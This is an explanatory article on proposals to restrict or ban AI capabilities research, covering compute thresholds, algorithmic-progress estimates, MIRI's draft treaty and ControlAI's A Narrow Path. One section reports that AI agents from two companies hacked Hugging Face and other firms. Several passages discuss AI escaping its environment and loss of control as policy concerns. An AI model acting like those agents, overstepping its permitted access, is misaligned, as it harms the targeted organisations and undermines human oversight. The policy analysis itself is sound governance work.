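# Proposals to restrict or ban research that makes AI algorithms more capable

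## What these proposals would restrict

Proposals to restrict AI capabilities research would limit, by law or treaty, the search for better methods of building AI systems. Most plans to slow AI development instead cap the computation a company may use to train a model, or the number of specialised chips it may gather in one place. A smaller group of campaigners, research institutes and legislators would go further and ban, license, classify or slow the research itself. They reason that better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a limit on computation alone becomes less effective over time. Most of them focus on artificial superintelligence (ASI), roughly AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary between bills and treaties.

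### Compute, data and algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) attributes an AI model's capability to three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data is the material a model learns from, such as text. Compute is the arithmetic and the chips that perform it. Algorithms are the methods, including the model's design and the procedure that adjusts the model during training.

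Engineers measure training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's performance, in operations per second, is then like the car's speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the speed of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, as 990 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) would take one chip about 32 years, so developers use thousands at once. A training method ten times as efficient would cut the single-chip time to a little over three years.

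The transformer is a clear example of such a method. Before 2017, many leading language programs used a design called LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. That year, researchers at Google published the transformer, which compares the words of a passage with one another directly, so chips can process the whole passage in parallel during training. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier teams, so the invention did not require a bigger computer.

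Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments that compared the two designs at different scales. At around 10^15 FLOP, a tiny training run by current standards, the other design needed about six times as much compute to match the transformer. At around 10^17 FLOP, it needed 28 times as much. So a method that saves a modest amount of compute in a small experiment can save far more in a large one.

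Algorithmic progress also includes less famous improvements. In 2022 researchers corrected a mistake in how developers balanced model size against the amount of training data. Another technique, mixture-of-experts, saves arithmetic by using only part of the model for each word. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, credits it with a twofold or perhaps threefold gain in efficiency.

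Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable or cheaper, unlike research on making them safe. The two sometimes overlap. For example, a safety technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a more useful product.

### Four things a law can reach

A law can restrict training runs, finished models, research itself, or the publication and teaching of results. Rules on training runs apply when a developer commits chips to a model, and can require the developer to give notice, get a permit or keep the run below a set size. Rules on finished models determine whether the company may sell access to the model or release its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run it.

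Neither kind of rule would have affected the Google team that developed the transformer in 2017. Their experiments were far smaller than any compute threshold now in use, and what they released was a paper. To stop them, a government would have had to regulate either the design and testing of new methods or the publication of the results. A ban on the research would have at least delayed the transformer, while a ban on publication would have left Google free to use it but denied it to everyone else, including OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT on it.

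Research and publication are also much harder to police than hardware, because few firms can make chips but algorithms are easy to copy. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. That comparison can also be used to argue against restricting research, since the paper says that the science behind the bomb was largely public before the war and that building a weapon still took an enormous industrial effort.

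### The instruments

An outright ban can cover all work toward superintelligence or something much narrower. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, for instance, includes a ban on automated AI research, meaning AI research and development done largely by AI systems.

Under a licensing system, an activity needs an authority's prior permission. Mark and Scher call this "approval regulation" and model it on the US agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors, all of which require developers to demonstrate safety before going ahead. Their version would apply to training, the release of weights and online access. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) describes a similar regime, in which the US government would license hardware and the creation and dissemination of frontier systems. Neither list includes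 research. ControlAI's policy brief for Britain also proposes licensing, with three tiers tied to compute thresholds.

Classifying information makes it an offence to disclose it without authorisation. The precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even when a private citizen produces it. Classification need not stop research, because people with clearance can continue it. In the United States, it would also raise the problem of prior restraint, because courts presume that government orders stopping speech before publication are unconstitutional.

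Limiting publication can be milder than making research a state secret. A government might forbid the release of certain results, or merely refuse to fund researchers who release them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) recommends restricting the publication of algorithmic improvements that could make it possible to build superintelligence with much less compute. It also recommends efforts to steer key researchers toward safer work.

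A slowdown triggered by a threshold does not affect research until a measured condition is met. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed such a scheme in August 2026. Analysts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that level, incentives would shift its chips and staff toward applications of existing AI, safety work, or making society more resilient. IFP acknowledges that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today, so "slowdown" here means slower than progress would be without restraint.

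### Who makes the proposals

ControlAI is a non-profit campaign group that lobbies legislators in Britain and the United States. It believes that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, and that attempts to build superintelligence would risk human extinction. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent anyone from building such a system for at least 20 years.

MIRI, a research institute in California, has the same fear but is more certain of it. Its draft treaty opens by arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction, as MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues argue that readers can accept the treaty without being that certain, since even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

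The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes that the United States and China slow AI research so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control over AI is more likely than not if the current race continues, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

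IFP, an innovation policy think tank in Washington, is the least alarmed of these groups. It worries that automated research could produce new means of cyber or biological attack faster than anyone can build defences, weaken human control over models, and concentrate power in a single company. It also worries that the political reaction to such harms might include crude measures like a ban on data centres.

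In a paper, Alex Mark, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher, of MIRI, ask which of these measures would survive in court. They are concerned about misaligned superintelligence, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and about misuse by rogue actors. Scher also co-wrote the MIRI treaty, so their legal analysis is not disinterested. MIRI has since retitled the paper and, in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents it as a starting point for further work.

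### What existing law leaves free

Governments have restricted whole fields of research before, though rarely. Nuclear physics is the best-known case, and cryptography is another. According to *Restricting Dangerous Research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the United States classed cryptography as a munition in 1954, which made exporting it without approval a federal crime and exposed academics to legal risk over some collaborations.

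The main AI rules have targeted chips, models and companies rather than research that makes algorithms more capable. American export controls cover AI chips and the equipment for making them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set requirements for models above a compute threshold, until President Trump revoked it. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law in force, regulates companies that provide or deploy AI, with extra duties for the most compute-intensive general-purpose models.

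The Act has two exemptions for research, and both remain in force. Article 2(6), in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts AI systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission's guidance interprets the Act the same way.

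The scope of these exemptions came into dispute in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. The Commission's AI Office began questioning the two companies around 14 October, when Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The answer may depend largely on when a model counts as "in service", since a company's own staff can use one heavily before any customer does. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. But the case concerns the AI agents' conduct and the companies'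 responsibility for it, so even a decision against both companies would leave researchers free to look for cheaper ways to train models and to publish what they find.

### The proposals in order of date

- 2023: Markus Anderljung and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early case for government oversight and licensing of frontier models.
- October 2024: ControlAI publishes *A Narrow Path*.
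- 2025: ControlAI takes its policies to national legislators through the Direct Institutional Plan.
- 26 August 2025: Aaron Scher outlines a treaty with training bans and research limits in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025).
- September 2025: Mark and Scher examine the licensing of AI models and the classification of AI research under US law.
- November 2025: MIRI's governance team publishes the full text of a draft treaty, with an article on restricted research.
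- April 2026: MIRI repeats its call for limits on publishing algorithmic improvements.
- 9 July 2026: the AI Futures Project releases *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covers the same day.
- July 2026: more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development.
- August 2026: IFP proposes a slowdown triggered by thresholds.
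- 3 September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as the Washington Examiner reports in *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).
- By December 2026: the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a ControlAI draft, in the UK Parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

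## Why limits on computing power led to calls for limits on research

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22, and place every cluster of more than 16 H100s under inspection. They expect better training methods to make those limits less effective, so they would also restrict research, although they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The strength of their argument depends on how fast training methods improve and whether those methods would keep improving under a cap.

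### How fast the compute requirement falls

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected scores for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The scores measure only how well the models predict the next word in text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection.

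The researchers then fitted an equation to the scores. They began with a "scaling law", which relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text. A, B, α and β are constants. A bigger model or more text lowers the loss. To account for algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a model from 2020 performs like a larger model from 2015. Their estimate of progress is the growth rate that best fits the scores. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that did well at predicting the performance of models left out of the fit.

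In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold. The transformer was separately estimated to reduce the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, though with a wider interval of 3.3-fold to 45.7-fold.

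Ho and colleagues were cautious about extrapolating over long periods. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but their data does not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

Even if the computing power needed for a dangerous capability falls only threefold a year, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^22 in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster, would take two years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP and 7.3 days to complete one of 10^22, assuming low-precision arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed. The 16 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. In a little over four years, the time this cluster needs to train a model with the dangerous capability would therefore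 fall from two years to about a week.

Most newer estimates are higher, partly because they include some of the gains from post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or problem-solver. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, estimates about sixfold a year by its main method. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method, tracking the smallest training run that had yet reached each level of capability and drawing a line through the points for each level. For 2023 to 2025, the median line fell 16-fold a year and a weighted average fell about 60-fold.

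One reader objected that the method's detailed results ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, and blamed the high estimate on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and got the same median, with a weighted average of 44-fold. The reader withdrew that point but still distrusted the method. The two then made similar forecasts for the following year, with Scher predicting a 20-fold fall and the reader roughly a 13-fold fall.

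Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, has also raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, he guesses that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year across all training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". At that rate, the hundredfold fall in the worked example takes two years.

If a treaty halted frontier AI development before anyone built superintelligence, these higher numbers would probably overstate how soon a hidden project could build it. Scher measures how quickly developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. Those developers know that the goal is attainable, and they can train on the stronger model's output, a shortcut known as distillation. A developer seeking a capability that no model yet has lacks both advantages. The catch-up rate would be a better guide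 to how soon today's strongest models become cheap to reproduce.

Some recent estimates of algorithmic progress are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at the cost of running models instead of training them. It found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, with about threefold a year coming from better algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

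*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives the lowest figure, a 1.57-fold rise in efficiency a year. Patel and Han took a published model design and a published text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained combinations of them with at most 10^19 FLOP. Over the whole period, better text raised efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show many improvements, and that they tested neither synthetic data nor text from new sources.

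Millidge (2025) had made a similar argument a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, while allowing that new algorithms were starting to count for more. If both analyses are right, a law that restricted only algorithms in the narrow sense would miss a large source of progress. The MIRI draft avoids this gap because its definition of the methods behind frontier models includes the selection and generation of data, but this also makes the draft broader.

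### Steady progress, sudden jumps and other methods

Scher and colleagues see steady algorithmic progress as the most predictable of three dangers. As the compute requirement falls, inspectors have to find smaller clusters. If nothing interrupts the trend, ordinary consumer computers eventually become dangerous. The treaty's drafters doubt that governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

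Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps in progress than about steady improvement, because jumps are more likely to come as a surprise. If methods improved by a steady threefold each year, governments would see the agreement weakening and could respond. An invention on the scale of the transformer would bring roughly two years of progress at once, perhaps with little warning. Scher and colleagues suggest that the next such invention might make much better use of fine-tuning, or of the computation a model performs while answering a question.

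All of today's leading models rely on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. A different method might need so little compute that no cap could restrict it. The draft therefore lets the treaty's authorities extend the research limits to other approaches, including brain-inspired AI, if those seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, made a detailed case for this possibility in 2025. He thinks that the human cortex relies on a fairly simple general learning method that nobody has yet worked out, and that a small team that found it might reach superintelligence without a large data centre. Byrnes had earlier estimated the computing power needed in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, using the brain's own activity as an upper limit. He counts at most 10^14 signals passing between neurons each second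 and allows one arithmetic operation for each. The resulting 10^14 operations per second is about a tenth of an H100's speed and close to that of an RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to gamers.

On that assumption, compute caps look nearly useless. A machine that learned at 10^14 operations a second for the equivalent of 20 years would use about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the treaty's threshold for a ban. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about six and a half weeks.

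Critics dispute estimates of how many chips it takes to match a brain. A commenter on the hardware essay points out that signals in the brain are sparse, with most connections silent at any moment, and that graphics chips handle such circuits very differently from brains. Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. If every connection in the brain needs one byte of storage, the total is about 68 terabytes, which would take about 960 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to hold. The chips alone would cost $24 million, and the cluster would equal about 300 H100s, large enough that the treaty's inspectors would be looking for it. Byrnes replies, in effect, that most of that storage is redundant. He estimates that the information a brain has learned is no more than about 100 billion bits, or 12 gigabytes, which fits on one gaming card.

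Researchers also disagree about whether there is an undiscovered method that needs far less computing power. Some believe that language models already do most of what the cortex does, which would mean no such method exists. Byrnes thinks the cortex does something essential that language models don't. Nobody has built the kind of system he describes, so the evidence consists of the brain's existence and some rough arithmetic about it. But if he is right, limits on research would be hard to enforce too, because the work would need little more than an idea and a good desktop computer.

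### Whether a cap would stop the research anyway

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a compute cap might slow the search for better methods without a separate ban on research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how large this effect would be. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty, so he has a stake in the answer.

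Barnett listed 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, or into their direct predecessors. All 36 concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the arithmetic operations in all the experiments it reported, and worked out the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

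Many of the innovations took little computation to develop. The transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s could repeat all its experiments in about 42 minutes. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a full model. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory across many chips, needed a cluster as fast as about 50 H100s.

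Barnett then asked how many of these innovations would have been possible under various caps on compute. About half would have been possible if a law had limited researchers to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, or to eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

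However, half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, because Barnett counts a minor adjustment and the transformer equally. He leaves weighting them by the compute they save to future work. His figures also exclude failed experiments, earlier research that the successful papers built on, and later tests at larger scale, so developing an innovation could take much more compute than he reports. He had no access to the internal methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and he left out post-training, which has since become a major source of gains.

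Caps on computing power look even weaker when researchers adapt to them. Researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. They might also turn to inventions that suit small systems, which would direct talent toward the kind of progress that undermines a cap.

The trend in compute use supports the case for caps. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, total compute use rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical new innovation would need about 10^24 FLOP and a cluster of around 1,000 H100s by 2028, so caps at that level might slow research. But the growth partly reflects how much compute researchers had available, and Barnett's data cannot show how much of it they needed.

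### Gains that appear only at large scale

Barnett's study is about how much computing power it takes to find a new method. A cap could also reduce the benefit of a method once someone has found it. The main evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), an attempt to identify the particular inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

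Researchers trained small transformers, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from moving away from the older LSTM design, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

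Gundlach and colleagues repeated the comparison at a range of sizes. Refinements made to the transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with size. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data also helped large runs much more than small ones, which hardly benefited. If these trends extend to a typical notable model of 2023, trained with about 10^22 FLOP, the changes together account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. The two scale-dependent changes supply 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the period may be only about 20-fold.

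On this account, much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries was a couple of old ones becoming more useful as companies bought more chips. If a cap stopped training runs from growing, much of the apparent progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues themselves say that regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Forethought applies this point to MIRI's treaty. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, it calculates that the compute requirement halves every 13 months when training runs stay at 10^18 FLOP, compared with every 7 months when they grow as they did historically. At the slower pace, the hundredfold fall in the worked example takes about 7.2 years instead of 4.2. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than MIRI assumed, which reduces the need for a research ban. Most of the progress behind even the 13-month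 figure came from one invention, the transformer.

The same evidence counts against plans that restrict research while letting training runs grow. As compute increases, even a crude version of a method whose advantage depends on scale beats the old method by a wide margin, so researchers are more likely to discover it by chance.

Specialists disagree about how far to trust the finding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes it as established that past progress favoured large training runs. It models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough compute to exploit them. In that case, even a leap in algorithm quality produced by AI systems doing the research would not help until the developer had more chips. Epoch AI is less convinced. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and their results were extrapolated by several orders of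 magnitude. The analysis also leaves out post-training. AI capabilities rose in the year before Ho's article although training compute barely grew, and he attributes the rise more to better data than to scale.

The data explanation suggests that a cap would be less effective. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good part. If so, a developer confined to small runs could still improve its models by selecting better data after the scale-dependent gains had stopped.

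MIRI's ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, millions of times the size of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so a method that helps only in large runs would still help up to that point. Nobody has measured how quickly methods improve for runs held at 10^24 FLOP. The scale-dependence result weakens the claim of a threefold fall every year but doesn't provide a replacement figure.

Sudden jumps also look more dangerous if a few changes of architecture supplied most of the gains, because a long quiet period under a cap on computing power would then be poor evidence of safety. The transformer, which brought the largest gain, was among the discoveries on Barnett's list that took less computing power to make.

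### Lowering the cap instead

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, instead favours leaving research free, limiting compute, and lowering the limit as algorithms improve. Governments would keep counting chips, the task they are best equipped for, and would not have to decide which ideas are dangerous or monitor the people who have them.

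MIRI's draft contains the same mechanism. In an emergency, its technical body can immediately change the FLOP thresholds and the permitted cluster size for up to 30 days, or longer if the United States and China agree. The two approaches differ on whether limits on research are also needed.

How quickly a limit would have to fall depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. The table starts from MIRI's limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster. Assuming a constant rate of progress, it shows how long it would take for an equally protective limit to fall to one H100, and then to one gaming card. The gaming card is an RTX 4090, which Byrnes puts at about a twelfth of an H100's speed.

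| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis of the rate | 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s to one H100 | 16 H100s to one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small runs | 10.2 years | 6.1 years | 11.6 years |
| 1.9-fold | Forethought, runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 7.2 years | 4.3 years | 8.2 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years | 2.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |
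| 20-fold | Scher, catch-up | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

At the threefold yearly rate in MIRI's treaty, an adjustable cap would fall to the level of gaming computers in just under five years. Consumer hardware would also improve. Barnett cites a rise of about 1.3-fold a year in computing speed per dollar, which would shorten the time to just under four years for a card of the same price. The lowest estimated rates would allow about a decade, which a government that wanted a short pause might accept. But MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and at any of these rates that would require either monitoring ordinary computers or slowing the research.

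Enforcement would become difficult well before the limit reached a single card. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They chose a limit of 16 partly because lower limits are so hard to enforce, though they mention eight as a possible next step. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, lowering the limit from 16 to eight would offset less than eight months of progress. Each reduction would also make some legally bought clusters illegal, and officials would have to find them.

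Regulators who use an adjustable cap have to account for improvements they may not know about. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company can keep a new method secret, which slows its spread to smaller developers and helps the cap work for a while. But a regulator who sets the limit based on published methods will set it too high for that company, and may not learn of the mistake until the method leaks or another team finds it. AI systems that do research could shorten the time regulators have to adjust the cap. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, notes that many past improvements in training data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trying many options and testing the results.

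## ControlAI's plan, A Narrow Path

In 2023, a year before ControlAI published its plan, its founder Andrea Miotti co-wrote a shorter proposal, a draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which would limit training compute at two levels. Countries that joined would ban all models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, including military ones. Developers of models trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards, such as outside audits and information security rules.

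Miotti and his co-author expected the cap to weaken over time, as better algorithms and smaller discoveries, such as new ways of prompting a model, reduced the computing power that dangerous systems need. Delegates would therefore meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit, and a new international agency would eventually adjust both limits. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer who stayed just under the limit could, a year after a review, build a system that would have taken three times as much compute at the time of the review. If it falls to a tenth, which is Epoch AI's guess, the system would have taken ten times as much.

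The treaty would not restrict research on algorithms. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance that reduces the compute, data, time or money needed to develop advanced AI, or that makes AI more capable, but the term does not appear in any of its articles. The nearest thing to a research limit is a separate ban on developing human-level AI or superintelligence, which applies however little compute a project uses. Publishing a more efficient training method would not break that ban.

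### Twenty years in three phases

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan assumes there is a risk of human extinction from AI and addresses how to prevent extinction for at least 20 years without one country imposing its will on the rest. ControlAI said it had found no other plan that tried to cover the whole problem.

In Phase 0, "Safety", countries pass laws and set up regulators to stop anyone from building AI that people cannot control. ControlAI expects these measures, if governments carry them out properly, to hold off superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that secret projects and rivalry between states don't undermine the controls. It also includes an international research project called GUARD. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists use the time to learn how to measure intelligence and how to design powerful AI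 that stays under human control.

Most of the restrictions are in Phase 0, which has six policies. They would prohibit superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, and AI that can escape the environment its developers put it in. Developers would need to give a reasoned argument, called a safety case, that a system will not use its dangerous capabilities. The largest models would also need licences. National regulators would enforce the rules under an international treaty. They could stop a training run, revoke a licence permanently, prosecute individuals or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

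An early reader who checked the plan's introduction thought that only about half of its factual claims had proper support. ControlAI backed its claim that AI can rival humanity with a March 2023 magazine article whose author gave ChatGPT an IQ test. It gave no source for its claim that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The reader thought the first claim was likely true and the second possibly true. The plan's policies depend much more on the extinction risk, and the reader found the references for that mostly adequate.

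### What the licences cover

ControlAI has since turned Phase 0 into short briefs for legislators, which give specific figures for the licences. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes three licences.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down |
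| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres running above 10^17 FLOP per second | Tracking hardware and checking customers' identities |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Approval of changes, automatic if they bring no significant gain in capability |

A Narrow Path restricts human research indirectly. A researcher who works out a better training method, tests it in small runs and publishes it needs none of the plan's licences. However, anyone who rents chips from a large provider has to give a name, and anyone who wants to use a new method in a very large run has to apply for permission. The application licence restricts research slightly more because it also affects post-training. A developer could freely discover a post-training technique but would need approval to use it to make a licensed model much more capable.

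ControlAI's training threshold is high compared with other proposals. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for runs a thousand times smaller. Miotti's own 2023 draft treaty would have banned everything above 10^24 FLOP, so it would have made a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP illegal, while ControlAI's brief would require no training licence for it. A treaty and a national licensing scheme are different instruments, since a national regulator can add other rules below its thresholds. Still, ControlAI's scheme leaves much more room for algorithmic progress before any official looks at a model.

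The compute licence applies to clusters of roughly 100 H100s or more, using the chip speed that Scher and colleagues give. A cluster just under that size, with its chips running at half their peak speed, would need more than six years for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after about two years the same capability would need only 10^24 FLOP, and the cluster could finish in under eight months. Neither the cluster nor the run would then require a licence, unless the regulator had lowered the thresholds.

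ControlAI would give an AI Safety Board the power to define the thresholds and to order models shut down. A group of scientists would advise the board on new capabilities and risks. The brief refers only to adapting to future developments in AI. It does not mention algorithmic efficiency and, unlike the 2023 treaty, sets no date for a review.

One critic, who had written a rival plan called *A path to human autonomy*, thought the main weakness of ControlAI's approach was that governments can't easily block algorithmic progress by regulating and monitoring large data centres. According to the rival plan, if AI systems began to improve themselves, they could find algorithms so efficient that anybody who knew them could build a self-improving AI agent on a home computer. The plan treats this as one of the less likely developments, but no threshold for data centres would help if it happened.

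ControlAI's best answer is that its prohibitions do not depend on thresholds. Superintelligence, escape and AI-led improvement would be illegal on a machine of any size, and the regulator could delete the system and prosecute its developers. This closes the gap in the law, but detection is harder. The regulator would rely on licences to know where to look, and a project small enough to need no licence would also be unregistered.

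### The rule against AIs improving AIs

The plan's only direct restriction on research is a prohibition that ControlAI calls "No AIs Improving AIs". ControlAI explains the prohibition in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government. It says the leading companies have publicly stated that they will hand much of their research to AI systems once those systems can do it. ControlAI argues that human researchers would soon become irrelevant, after which no company or country would control what happened. In March 2025, ControlAI thought that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can do might be only two to four years away.

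ControlAI limited the rule to "found systems" so that it would not cover all software. These are AI systems found by a mathematical optimisation process rather than written by people. The standard example is a neural network. Engineers write a training program, which then adjusts billions of numbers to reduce the model's errors. Nobody chooses those numbers, and usually nobody can say what any one of them does. A tax calculator is not a found system, because a programmer wrote each of its rules.

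The rule would apply to a language model that redesigned the training procedure for its successor and then ran the training, but not to a human researcher who worked out the same procedure without AI help, even if the resulting models were identical. It would also not apply to a language model that wrote the code for an online shop, since the shop is not an AI system.

The rule therefore bans a method of research but no topics. This makes it narrower than a ban on capabilities research, but in one respect harder to enforce. An inspector cannot tell from a finished algorithm whether a person or a machine thought of it, so they would have to examine records of what a company's staff asked their AI systems to do.

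One early critic of the plan wanted to drop the rule. The critic thought it addressed few dangers that the rest of Phase 0 did not already cover, or addressed them badly. The critic also thought a strict version would be too unpopular to pass, while a weak one would achieve little. The critic preferred a less demanding plan that kept the other three safety conditions and relied more on reacting to dangers as they appeared.

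ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems removes most of the downside, because the rule would apply to a very small share of all AI activity and leave most harmless software alone. Another reader then asked whether the definition covered nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, since optimisation produces all their weights.

Even if ChatGPT is a found system, it would still be legal to build, sell and use for anything except improving other AI. How much the rule would restrict AI companies depends on how much of their ordinary work counts as "improving". An engineer may ask a chatbot to fix an error in a training program. A data team may use one model to select or write training text for another, and Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better text has been a larger source of progress than better model designs. A strict reading would forbid all of this. If the work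 instead counts as human whenever a person approves it, a company could automate nearly all of it as long as an employee approved the results.

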